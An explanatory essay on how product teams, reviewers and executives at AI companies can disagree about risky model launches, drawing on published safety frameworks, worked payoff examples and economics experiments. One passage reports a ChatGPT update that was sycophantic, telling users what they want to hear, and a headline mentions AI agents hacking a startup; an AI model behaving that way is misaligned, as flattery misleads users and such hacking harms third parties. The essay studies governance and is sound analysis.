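# Internal incentive misalignment over risky deployments in AI companies

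## What does it mean for a team and its company to disagree about risk?

AI companies decide many times a year whether to release a model, add a feature, or deploy a new system internally. Internal incentive misalignment means that a team gains from a risky release while other teams, the company's owners, or people outside the company bear most of the loss if it goes wrong. Such a team may push for releases that the company as a whole would reject, even if no one lies or breaks a rule.

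Economists treat this as a principal–agent problem. An agent makes a decision, or supplies the information for it, on behalf of a principal. The textbook example is managers acting for the shareholders who hire them. The chain is longer in an AI company, where directors rely on a chief executive, who relies on reviewers, who rely on the engineers who built the system.

### From the builders to the chief executive

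Suppose a product team at OpenAI has built an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own, to find and repair security holes in customers' code. Attackers could use the same ability to find holes to exploit. The team wants to deploy the agent this month because a competitor has nearly caught up.

The team is invented, but the route to approval comes from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what must be in place before it proceeds. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that the company had begun to rewrite the framework after a model named Astra came near the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

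The first step is to decide whether the rules apply. They cover a new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards addresses the risk. In unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from across the company, decides. The agent then goes through automated tests with pass marks OpenAI set in advance, and the advisory group receives the results in a Capabilities Report. The group judges whether the agent has reached the "High" level, which in cybersecurity includes automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for a deeper study, such as having outside experts attack the system.

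If the agent is rated High, the group needs a Safeguards Report that lists the ways the launch could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the remaining risk. Based on the report, the group can recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or recommend further safeguards or a narrower release. It commits to keeping its demands as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

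The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides and accepts the remaining risk on the company's behalf. That person can decide without the advisory group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The group can therefore advise against a launch but cannot block it. The same leadership appoints the group's chair and appoints its members for one-year terms. The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

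The team that built the agent makes no formal decisions in this sequence. It influences the outcome through what it knows and what it passes on. The framework doesn't specify which team writes the two reports, but whoever writes them is an agent in the economist's sense, whatever their position in the organisation.

The review also covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A launch could lose the company its largest customers and lead to several years of lawsuits without coming near that threshold. The company has to catch such a launch through other, less public procedures.

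Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and rule on the deployment plans that follow from it. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses part of the board and has no financial stake in the company.

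### The same system, used only by staff

Suppose the team had built the agent for OpenAI's own engineers. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, and external deployment as making it available to customers or the public. They point out that internal versions often run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Staff may use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to launch training runs or change experimental code, which customers' chatbots cannot do.

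Internal and external deployment differ considerably in who bears the risk. The people who want a system deployed internally are often the people who will use it, so they benefit directly from faster work. Internal deployment also lacks the customer complaints, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that discipline an external launch. It tends to come early, too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the sequence as research in a sealed environment, then internal deployment, then external deployment.

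The companies' rules cover internal use unevenly. OpenAI's rules cover significant internal agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, and they require protection against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal use of a system rated High in cybersecurity. For a system rated High in biology, they require safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. If Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days.

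### What each group knows and decides

The division of labour varies between companies, and small ones merge several of these roles. A typical large developer looks roughly like this.

| Group | What it knows best | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Customers, rivals, promised dates, trials with users | What to build and when to propose a launch |
| Research | How the model behaves and where it behaves oddly | Which version to put forward; which tools to use in its own work |
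| Safety | Results of dangerous-capability tests; misuse of earlier releases | Usage rules and enforcement; advice on safeguards |
| Security | How an intruder or an insider could steal or misuse the model | Access controls and monitoring |
| Executives | Finances, competition, the full list of planned launches | Go or no-go; staff and computing power for safeguards |
| Board | Mostly what executives report to it | Whether to review or reverse; who is chief executive |

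Different people in a company know different things about a launch, and some of that knowledge comes only after release. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that monitor how people use its models after release, act against abuse, and share what they learn with the safety teams working upstream. Those teams know how the last launch went wrong, and the product team knows what customers will pay for in the next one. The executive who has to weigh these considerations usually doesn't have first-hand knowledge of either.

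### Three tests

A person's exposure to a launch is the share of its gains and losses that falls on that person, whether in money, career, workload or reputation. People are exposed to safety measures in the same way. In August 2026, while OpenAI was bringing its training runs up to new requirements, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said of the time this would take that "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Constantin put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Researchers are certain to feel these burdens, and feel them immediately, whereas the accident that a delay prevents is never seen and might have harmed someone else.

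That asymmetry is common, and it alone does not show that a team and its company disagree about a launch. They disagree only if three conditions all hold.

1. **The group that favours the launch bears less of the loss than the company does.** The comparison has to take in the gain too. A team that received a twentieth of every gain and paid a twentieth of every loss would, if it minded risk as much as the company does, rank launches exactly as the company does. Trouble starts when its share of the loss drops below its share of the gain. The practical way to check is to ask what happens to the team leader's bonus, promotion and next six months of work in each event.

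2. **The launch has a wide spread of outcomes.** Variance is the statistician's measure of how far results scatter around their average, and a high-variance launch is one where a large gain and a large loss are both possible. The security agent qualifies: it might win a market or arm a criminal. If the worst result of a launch is a week of repairs, a team that escapes the loss has escaped very little, and its opinion and the company's will rarely part.

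3. **The company, with the same information, would refuse.** "The company" here is shorthand for a decision-maker who had to bear all of the firm's gains and losses and who knew everything the team knew.

The condition about refusal is by far the hardest to establish. An executive's signature does not settle it, since the executive may have signed without seeing a worrying test result, or may personally stand to gain more and lose less than the owners do. In the latter case, the conflict is between the chief executive, as agent, and the board, as principal. The outcome does not settle it either, since a launch can fail even if the risk was worth taking, or succeed even if it wasn't. Better evidence would be a test result that the team never shared, or a board that reversed the decision once it had all the information. Outsiders seldom see either, so most public accounts of a failed launch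 leave this condition unproven.

Misalignment can also make a team too cautious. A reviewer who is blamed for every failure but gets no credit for successes has reason to reject launches that the company should make. Adding more such reviewers will reduce false approvals (launches the company should have refused) but increase false rejections.

### Three situations that look the same from outside

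When all three conditions hold, the company can address the problem itself. It can make the team share the loss, move the decision to someone who already shares it, or get the team's information to that person intact. These remedies do little in other situations that look the same, where a team is eager to launch, a colleague is alarmed, and the launch goes ahead.

Sometimes the whole company wants the risk. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is one party's claim in a lawsuit, but if it is right, a team that hurries a launch is doing what its employer wants. Tying the team's pay more closely to the company's fortunes would make it hurry more. Stronger internal review would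 not help much either, because the leadership that wants the launch appoints the reviewers. Pressure has to come from owners, directors, courts or regulators, who can change what the company stands to lose or replace those who run it. However, a firm that knowingly makes a large bet and can cover the loss itself has no incentive problem to fix.

Staff may also disagree in good faith about how likely a deployment is to cause harm. OpenAI once launched a ChatGPT update because evaluations and user trials had gone well, although some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company later said that launching it was the wrong call. It had no launch test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and began adding one afterwards. This sort of remedy suits a dispute over facts, because a better test, an independent evaluation or a small trial release might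 show how a model will behave, while changing someone's bonus would not.

In practice, a disagreement about risk is hard to distinguish from a conflict of interest, because people who stand to gain from a launch can sincerely convince themselves that the risk is low. A company could record each group's predictions and compare them with what happened. If the groups that gain from launches are repeatedly too optimistic, more testing alone will not correct the bias. Even then, the cause might be that optimistic people apply for product jobs, rather than that incentives distort their judgment.

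The last possibility is that the company gains while society loses. The team and its employer then agree, and the people who would object have no part in the decision. Anthropic describes the pressure behind this as a collective action problem: if one developer paused to build protections and the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declines to commit to the industry-wide measures alone. OpenAI says it may adjust its own safeguards if it can confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and OpenAI must disclose it publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

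Aligning a team perfectly with a company that plans a harmful launch would only make the team better at carrying it out. The remedy is a rule that also binds competitors, or liability that makes the firm bear the losses it causes outsiders. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have proposed common safety standards so that companies that take more precautions are not at a competitive disadvantage, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They left open who would enforce the standards. Competition is also a convenient argument for a company that wanted to launch anyway. Anthropic has one internal check on this argument. Its board and the Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report when the claim that rivals' systems pose the risk regardless plays a major part in a decision to go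 ahead.

A single launch can fall into more than one of these classes. The hypothetical security agent might be a bad bet for OpenAI and also a danger to people who never bought it. Fixing the team's incentives would protect those people only if OpenAI would bear enough of the harm that the company itself would refuse to launch.

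## How can a launch pay for a team and cost its company?

Suppose the launch of the invented security agent has a 90% chance of gaining the company $100m and a 10% chance of losing it $1,500m. Multiply each result by its probability, add the two together, and the company expects to lose $60m:

0.9 × $100m − 0.1 × $1,500m = −$60m

The team that built the agent receives 2% of any gain, through bonuses and promotions. If the launch fails, its members bear $5m of the loss themselves, in forgone pay, damaged careers and months of repair work. The team therefore expects to gain $1.3m:

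0.9 × $2m − 0.1 × $5m = $1.3m

Everyone else in the company, taken together, expects to lose $61.3m. They all agree on the odds, and nobody has hidden anything.

For the team to be indifferent about launching, a failure would have to cost it $18m, because a 10% chance of losing $18m cancels the $1.8m it expects from success. In a team of twenty, each person would risk losing $900,000 for a reward of $100,000. Few people would take a job with that penalty, and even fewer could pay it.

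Even $18m would settle only this launch. A more general test is the highest chance of failure each party would accept. That limit equals the party's gain from success divided by the sum of that gain and its loss from failure.

| Who decides | Gain on success | Loss on failure | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | $100m | $1,500m | 6.25% |
| Team bearing $5m | $2m | $5m | 28.6% |
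| Team bearing $18m | $2m | $18m | 10% |
| Team bearing $30m | $2m | $30m | 6.25% |

With a 2% share of the gains, the team has the same limit as the company only if it also bears 2% of the loss, or $30m. Alternatively, the company could leave the team's personal cost at $5m and cut its share of gains to a third of one per cent. A successful launch would then earn the whole team about $333,000, and the reward would lose most of its purpose.

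The gap also gives the team less reason than the company to find out how risky the launch is. The company should expect to gain $36m from the launch if the true chance of failure is 4%, and to lose $124m if it is 14%. A test that could tell these cases apart would be worth millions to the company. The team wants to launch in either case, so for the team the test would only delay the launch.

### Why a wider spread of outcomes pays

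The security agent is a bad bet on average as well as a risky one. To isolate the effect of risk, compare two launches that each bring in $10m on average. One brings in $10m for certain, and the other has an even chance of gaining $100m or losing $80m. The second is a mean-preserving spread of the first, which Rothschild and Stiglitz defined in *Increasing Risk* as a change that moves probability from the middle of a distribution towards its ends without changing the average.

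A risk-neutral company is indifferent between the two launches, and a risk-averse one prefers the certain $10m. A team that gets 2% of gains and bears no losses expects $0.2m from the certain launch and $1m from the gamble. If the gamble's bad result were a loss of $180m, the company would expect to lose $40m, but the team would still expect $1m because it bears none of the loss.

This can happen because the team's pay is zero for any company loss and rises by two cents for each dollar the company gains. Economists call such a pay schedule convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A gamble between two results gives an average pay on that line, while a certain result equal to the gamble's average gives the pay on the graph, which is the same or lower. So under convex pay, spreading results out around the same average never lowers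 expected pay, and raises it whenever the results lie on both sides of a bend.

That statement is about average pay, but a person who dislikes risk may turn down a gamble that pays more on average. *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) models both average pay and the employee's attitude to risk. A company offers a pay schedule, and an employee chooses how hard to work. Before the final result determines the pay, the employee sees how the work is turning out and can add any gamble that leaves the average result unchanged. The employee gambles wherever the schedule makes his or her utility (the value placed on the money) convex in the company's results, meaning that a gain would add more utility than an equal loss would remove. The paper proves that the company does at least as well with a schedule that gives the employee no reason to gamble. If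 the employee doesn't mind risk and pay cannot fall below a floor, the best schedule is a straight line across all results, including losses.

Paying the team along a straight line is expensive when a launch could cause a very large loss. A line with a 2% slope that reaches zero at a loss of $1,500m pays the team $32m for a success and $30m for launching nothing. The team would then refuse to launch the security agent, which would bring it only $28.8m on average, but the company would owe it $30m for a year without a launch.

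Bonuses that depend on a target have the same kind of bend. Barron and colleagues give the example of executives who expect to miss an earnings target and cut maintenance or research to reach it, accepting a small chance of a large loss later. They also show that moving output from one period to another, as salespeople do to fill a quota, is mathematically equivalent to adding risk. A team with a bonus for launching before the end of the quarter can do both by skipping a test to make the date.

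### The argument's origin in corporate debt

Economists first studied this problem in owners and lenders. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, asked why nobody runs a large company by investing a little of their own money and borrowing the rest. Part of their answer was that no one would lend $100m to a business in which the owner had invested $10,000. The owner would choose projects with very high payoffs, even if they were very unlikely to succeed, because the owner would keep most of the gain from a success while the lenders would bear most of the loss from a failure.

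In their worked example, an owner can choose between two projects with the same cost and the same average payoff, one riskier than the other. The owner promises lenders the safer project, sells them bonds, and then switches to the riskier one. The bondholders receive at most the fixed sum in their contract, even if the risky project does very well, and they absorb the shortfall if it does badly. The owner keeps everything above that sum. The owner's shares therefore work like a call option, a right to buy the firm back from the lenders at a fixed price, and an option gains value as the possible outcomes spread out. Since the two projects are worth the same in total, the owner's gain from switching comes entirely from the bondholders.

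Jensen and Meckling then lower the average payoff of the risky project. The owner's gain now equals the bondholders' loss minus the fall in the whole firm's value, so the owner can gain even though the firm is worth less. The same arithmetic applies to the security agent. The rest of the company loses $61.3m, the company as a whole loses $60m, and the team gains the $1.3m difference.

A whole company, like the owner, can expect to gain from a launch because others would bear part of the loss if it failed. If the firm had only $500m to lose, its shareholders would expect to gain $40m from launching the security agent, and creditors and injured customers would bear the other $1,000m of the loss from a failure. The team and the shareholders would then both want the launch.

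The analogy with debt fails on who bears the loss. Lenders who foresee the switch to a riskier project pay less for the bonds, so in Jensen and Meckling's model the owner bears the loss and has good reason to accept checks. An AI team doesn't sell its launch to the company at a price. Executives who suspect overselling can discount every proposal, but that penalises careful teams along with reckless ones. Rules have limits too. Jensen and Meckling thought that contract terms that fully protected lenders would have to be "incredibly detailed", to the point where the lenders were practically managing the firm.

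### What widens the gap

The example so far assumes that the team is still at the company when the failure happens. If the failure instead takes two years to appear, and each member has a 60% chance of having left by then with their career intact, the expected personal cost of a failure drops from $5m to $2m. The team's expected gain rises to $1.6m, and the team will accept launches with up to a 50% chance of failing. Unless the company can claw back pay from people who have left, it can only make the penalty harsher for those who stay.

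In *Seeking Alpha*, Acharya, Pagano and Volpin (2013) blame excessive risk-taking on the combination of risks that take time to show and staff who can easily change employers. Their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Excess Risk Taking and Competition for Managerial Talent* (2014), gives the example of a trader who sets up a carry trade, typically by borrowing in a currency with low interest rates and lending in one with high rates. The trader leaves before anyone can tell whether the profits came from skill or were compensation for a risk that had not yet materialised.

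The managers in their model take risks even though they dislike risk. When managers cannot move, a firm learns who is talented and can insure those who turn out not to be. When rivals can hire managers away, the firm can no longer provide that insurance, and managers protect themselves by changing jobs or taking on risks that delay the discovery of their true ability. In the journal version (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2016), managers insure themselves by switching employer, and the harm is that firms assign people to the wrong projects. Both versions are theoretical, so they explain how mobility could encourage risk-taking but don't measure how often it does.

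People who stay may also escape the loss, because another team deals with it. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers of AI agents handle risk, most participants described trouble justifying safeguards on tight schedules, because the costs were tangible and the benefits abstract. One developer would make a system as reproducible as possible and considered the rest "basically the organization's responsibility". Another had built an agent on a different team's tool, and that team's code introduced a vulnerability. Fixing it was "not a priority for them", so the developer's team had to look for workarounds. These accounts can't establish that a company launched something it should have refused, but in the second case the team that could fix the problem wasn't the team that had to deal with it.

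Misaligned incentives can affect safeguards more than they affect the launch decision. Suppose a safeguard would halve the security agent's chance of failure, to 5%, but cost the team $1m in delay and extra work. For the company, the safeguard turns an expected loss of $60m into an expected gain of about $20m. But it raises the team's own expected gain from the launch by only $0.35m, less than its $1m cost. The team would therefore rather not build it, which makes the launch riskier before any executive sees the proposal. As Jensen and Meckling note, the economist Stewart Myers found a similar problem in corporate debt, where a firm with debts outstanding will pass up some profitable investments because the profit would go to its lenders.

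A team that has fallen behind has less to lose from a failed launch. Suppose executives will disband the team unless it launches successfully, and disbanding would cost its members the same $5m. A failed launch then leaves them no worse off than not launching, and a successful one leaves them $7m better off, so they will favour any launch that has some chance of success.

Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, found a similar pattern for a manager whose pay is a call option on the assets he controls. As the value of the assets approaches zero, the volatility he chooses goes to infinity. But the option sometimes leads him to take less risk than he would with his own money, and giving him more options leads him to reduce volatility. Predicting how someone with convex pay will behave therefore also requires knowing how far ahead or behind they are.

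Pay can also make a launch riskier by directing people's attention, even when it doesn't reward gambling. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker who divides his time between a task his employer can measure and one the employer can't. Their example is a contractor remodelling a home. The homeowner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. For a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work and divide it as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for punctuality, the contractor loses part of it for every hour he spends on detail, so he spends none. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best bonus is zero, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

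For an AI team, meeting the launch date corresponds to finishing on time, and looking for unexpected failures corresponds to attention to detail. The result is this extreme because the two tasks compete for the same hours and the unmeasured one is indispensable. Holmstrom and Milgrom find a stronger case for rewarding the measured task when doing one task makes the other easier. For instance, recording everything an AI agent does might help engineers both fix bugs faster and notice misuse.

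Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that an employer should group easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and reserve strong incentives for the first. A company that separates product work from safety work roughly follows this advice. The most visible event in the safety job is then a failed launch by the product team.

### The reviewer who refuses too much

A better launch might have a 98% chance of gaining the company $100m and a 2% chance of losing it $1,500m, for an expected gain of $68m. A reviewer who gets no credit for a success, but would suffer $500,000 of career damage from a failure, expects to lose $10,000 by approving it and nothing by refusing. This reviewer would accept only a launch with no chance of failure, and every launch has some.

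The reviewer's limit stays at zero, however small the penalty, as long as success brings no credit. A credit of about $33,000 for each approved launch that succeeds would raise the limit to the company's own 6.25%, because the credit would be a fifteenth of the penalty, just as the company's gain is a fifteenth of its loss.

Jensen and Meckling also noticed that lenders with enough power over a firm could force it into projects so safe that the lenders gained while the firm as a whole lost value. Managers who would struggle to find an equally good job may also avoid risks that shareholders want them to take, because they could lose their jobs if the firm went bankrupt.

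An over-cautious reviewer does not correct for an over-eager team. If both must agree to a launch, the reviewer will block some that are worth the risk. If the reviewer can only advise, executives may learn that the reviewer objects to everything and stop listening, and then the bad launches go ahead too.

### Where the model falls short

The team in the example cares only about its direct share of each result, but staff often own part of the company. If the team's members together held 0.5% of the shares, the security agent would cost them $0.3m in expected share value, and they would still have an expected net gain of $1m. They would need to hold about 2.2% to break even. A founder might own that much, but a single product team in a large company probably doesn't. Company-wide equity therefore reduces the misalignment but may not eliminate it.

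The effect of stock options on risk-taking is harder to predict. Their payoff is convex, which favours risk. But Billings (2019) argues in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?* that employees with much of their wealth in one firm's options also have more to lose from that firm's ups and downs, which could outweigh the convexity. Such employees might turn down risks that a shareholder with many other investments would welcome.

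Concern for the company's mission can influence a team the way owning shares would. A team that felt each dollar of the company's loss as 2.2 cents of its own would be indifferent about launching the security agent. If the team also cared about harm to outsiders, it would reach that point with even less concern for the company's losses. In the limiting case of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, worker and employer have the same objective, so a fixed wage achieves the best possible result and incentive pay adds nothing.

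A shared purpose can also lead a team to favour a launch. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a "rushed reasonable developer", who has the same values and beliefs as someone worried about safety but faces outside constraints, such as a competitor a year behind whose catching up would be a disaster. A team in that position may press for a risky launch to prevent the same harms that worry its critics, and its bonus may have little to do with that choice.

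Overconfidence leads to the same choice even without a conflict of interest. If the team bears 2% of losses as well as receiving 2% of gains, its interests match the company's. But if it believes that the security agent has a 3% chance of failure when the true figure is 10%, it will expect the company to gain $52m and itself to gain just over $1m, and it will argue for the launch in good faith. A larger penalty does little to stop it, because the team would go ahead until a failure cost it about $65m, more than three times the $18m at which a team with accurate odds would be indifferent.

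Good evidence that the risk is 10% would change the overconfident team's mind. The self-interested team already accepted that figure and would still launch, as it would at any risk below 28.6%. An experimenter can distinguish between the two explanations by fixing the odds and varying only who bears the loss.

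## Do people take more risk when others bear the loss?

In *Deciding for Others Reduces Loss Aversion*, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016) had a large random sample of Danes choose between real-money gambles, either for themselves or for someone else. People deciding for others took more risk than people deciding for themselves when losses were possible, but made the same choices when none of the gambles could end in a loss.

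The economists attribute the difference to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. They think emotion drives loss aversion and is weaker when someone else will bear the loss.

Weaker loss aversion can be good for a company. The launch from the previous section has an even chance of gaining $100m or losing $80m, so it brings in $10m on average. Someone who counts each dollar lost as two values it at −$30m and turns it down. Someone who counts gains and losses equally accepts it, as a risk-neutral company would, but still values the security agent at −$60m. Weaker loss aversion might therefore explain why a team accepts a gamble its members would refuse with their own savings, but a team with accurate odds would also need an incentive to push for a launch that loses money on average.

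The same economists added incentives in a later experiment, *Risking Other People's Money*, also on a large random sample (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2013, working paper). Some participants had hedged pay, which protected them against bad results, while others competed in a tournament, where pay depended on doing better than rivals. Both incentives led people to expose others to more risk than a baseline group did, though altruistic people responded less strongly. In the published version, Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2020) conclude that people responded to such incentives "without much apparent concern for stakeholders", and that it hardly takes "financial psychopaths" to produce this behaviour.

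A company can therefore have this problem even if it hasn't hired reckless people. Hiring people who care about others should reduce the problem, but nothing in the experiments suggests it would disappear.

Deciding for others, without any added incentive, has a less certain effect on risk-taking. *Delegated investment decisions and rankings* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2020) cites several experiments in which people took more risk with other people's money, and a substantial number in which they took less. Changing what the decision-maker earns seems to change behaviour more reliably.

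Staff at an AI company have much more at stake than these participants did, including their careers and perhaps much of their wealth. They also argue about launches in groups. Knowing the colleagues who would have to repair the damage may restrain them. But most of the customers and members of the public whom a launch could harm are strangers to the team, as the people at risk in experiments usually are to the participants, so restraint may be weakest when the harm falls outside the company.

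### When people fall behind

A tournament gives people two reasons to take risks, the prize and the wish to beat others. *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) separated these two motives in experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students.

A 2016 draft covering 204 of the professionals describes the basic game. Each started with €90 and played eight rounds. In each round, players divided their money between a safe asset that returned 1.5% and a risky one that returned 3.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 15.9%. They could borrow to invest up to twice their wealth in the risky asset. Each player had a one-in-five chance of receiving the final sum in cash. Some groups of six also saw an anonymous league table of their wealth after every round. The table did not affect pay, and the experimenters never revealed who came last.

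In the draft, professionals who saw the table took more risk on average than those who didn't, and those who had fallen behind took the most. A third version of the game was a tournament in which players who did worse than average earned nothing and the others were paid more the higher they ranked. The tournament did not increase risk-taking any more than the table alone did. In the published study, both the table and the tournament increased risk-taking among professionals who were behind, while students reacted only to the tournament.

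Kirchler and colleagues infer that limits on bonuses may be partly ineffective, because competition for rank can have similar effects to bonuses. An AI company that abolished launch bonuses might likewise find that a team behind its rivals still wanted to gamble. But the risky asset in this game paid more on average, so taking more risk could have been a sensible choice. Players also invested only for themselves, so their risk-taking harmed nobody else.

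The 2020 experiment by Kirchler and colleagues dealt with both points. It placed 805 finance professionals from the United States in groups of six and randomly gave them starting sums from $54 down to $31.50, in steps of $4.50. Each then chose between a certain $2.25 and a lottery with a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. The lottery is also worth $2.25 on average:

0.75 × $9 − 0.25 × $18 = $2.25

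The gamble therefore has the same average payoff as the certain payment but more risk, so a risk-averse person should refuse it. However, it offers a way to move up the ranking, because a win is worth two steps while the certain payment covers only half a step. A loss is equivalent to four steps down, but a player who starts in last place has no lower rank to fall to. The team facing disbandment in the previous section was in the same position.

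In one version of the experiment, the professionals played for themselves. In three others, they invested for clients who had brought their own money and agreed in writing to cover any losses. As before, rank had no effect on pay.

Professionals near the bottom took more risk than those above them, and the pattern was much the same whether the money was their own or a client's. Making the client more visible did not weaken the pattern. The professionals followed their own attitudes to risk, whatever they believed about their clients'. This differs from the Danish result, where people treated others' losses more lightly than their own. The professionals seem to have treated clients' money like their own, so their wish to catch up put clients' money at greater risk too.

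This result is more surprising because people usually take less risk when they have less money, and the players in last place had the least. Kirchler and colleagues also found tentative evidence that rank mattered less to professionals who received a flat payment whatever the client earned.

Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2024) measured a similar effect in *Skill, effort, luck*. They gave people starting sums according to rank. When effort or skill determined the rank, those in last place took on average 17.55 percentage points more risk than those in first. The gap was smaller when luck determined the rank. A product team that has fallen behind because a rival built a better model would probably attribute its position to skill.

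It is uncertain whether AI staff would react like the finance professionals or like the students. Kirchler and colleagues also surveyed 1,349 people and found that finance professionals cared more about outperforming others than academics or the general population did, and nearly as much as professional athletes. AI companies recruit many researchers from universities, which suggests that rankings would affect their staff less. But the companies also publish test scores that compare their models with rivals', which may attract competitive people or make staff more competitive. Researchers could test how AI staff react by giving them the same lottery with and without a league table.

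The 2020 experiment had three rounds, and after each one the professionals joined new groups with new starting sums, so nobody carried a loss or a bad reputation into the next round. A product team that survives a failed launch has to take its next proposal to the same executives, which gives it a reason for caution that the experiment removed.

### Companies with only one drug

The finance experiments test the wish to catch up, but no participant's job depended on the lottery. The survival of some drug companies can depend on a single product. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) studied 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies took into clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. It compared established companies with "early stage" companies, which had not yet successfully developed a drug.

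A drug normally passes through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety and dosage in a small group, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on many more patients. After each phase, the company has to decide whether to pay for the next.

Guedj and Scharfstein found that early-stage companies were more likely than mature ones to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. But their Phase II results were much less promising, and their drugs were less likely to go on to Phase III. Guedj and Scharfstein attribute this to a conflict between managers and shareholders. Managers of an early-stage company with only one viable drug are reluctant to abandon it, while managers with several drugs in development are more willing to drop a poor one.

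This closely resembles the situation of an AI team whose survival depends on one launch. In both cases, the people who know most about the product would lose their positions if it stopped, and someone else pays for it to continue. Both also involve a decision to continue or stop, which is closer to a launch review than dividing €90 between two assets is.

The pattern was stronger among early-stage companies with large cash reserves. This suggests the managers were not simply gambling because the money was about to run out. A company with plenty of cash could stop the trials and return the money to its shareholders, but its managers might then lose their jobs.

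However, early-stage and established companies differ in more than the number of their drugs. Established companies have more experience with trials and may be better at spotting a weak drug early. Companies also choose drugs based on both the expected profitability of the market and the compound's technical promise. *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (2009), a study of more than 3,000 American drug projects, treats this selection as a central problem in comparing established companies with biotechnology firms.

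Companies with one drug could succeed less often without making bad decisions, because companies with several can choose the most promising ones to test. Suppose a Phase II trial is worth paying for if the drug has at least a 10% chance of success. A company whose only drug has a 12% chance should run the trial. A company with five drugs, and enough specialists to test two, might drop the same drug because two others each have a 30% chance. The first company will succeed less often, yet its shareholders would have approved the trial. The result on cash reserves makes it less likely that selection explains the whole difference in success rates, but it does not show that shareholders would have refused any particular trial.

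Unlike a one-drug company, a large AI company can move people from a cancelled product to another one. Promising this to a team that faces disbandment would remove its desperation but leave most of the gap between the team and the company, since the team would still accept a 28.6% chance of failure and the company would accept 6.25%.

Testing a weak drug in Phase II costs shareholders money and may harm the patients in the trial, but the company still needs regulatory approval to sell it. Most AI launches need no such approval, so the developer's decision to go ahead can expose the public to risk immediately.

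### Bank chief executives who kept their shares

If people take too much risk because others bear the loss, a large personal stake should make them more careful. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 let economists examine this. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, looked at what the chief executives of 95 American banks owned at the end of 2006. The median chief executive held shares and options worth $35.6m, and the median holding was about eight times a year's pay.

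Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did no better in the 2007–2008 financial crisis, and by some measures they did worse. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured how many dollars each chief executive would gain if the bank's share price rose by 1%. A one-standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of that amount was associated with shareholder returns 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. They found that neither larger cash bonuses nor stock options predicted worse returns after controlling for bank characteristics such as size.

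More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no share sales, and a search found no transactions that would have protected them against a fall in the price. Their average loss on the shares was $31.5m, and the median was $5.1m. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that the chief executives probably took risks that they believed would benefit shareholders. If so, the executives resembled the overconfident team in the previous section, which shared the company's interests but misjudged the odds.

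This is strong evidence against the claim that chief executives knowingly bet against their own shareholders, but weaker evidence against misaligned incentives in general.

The link between stakes and returns depends on how one measures the stake. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no statistically significant relation between share returns and the percentage of the bank that the chief executive owned. One also can't tell from a single crisis whether a bet that failed was a bad one or a reasonable one.

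Shareholders may also have wanted the risk, because a failed bank's lenders and the public insurer of its deposits bear part of the loss. If so, giving the leaders more shares would not protect outsiders, just as it would not at the AI company that had only $500m to lose.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz also examined the next four highest-paid executives and found no link between those executives' incentives and their bank's returns. But their data doesn't cover trading desks or mortgage offices, which are the nearest equivalents of an AI product team.

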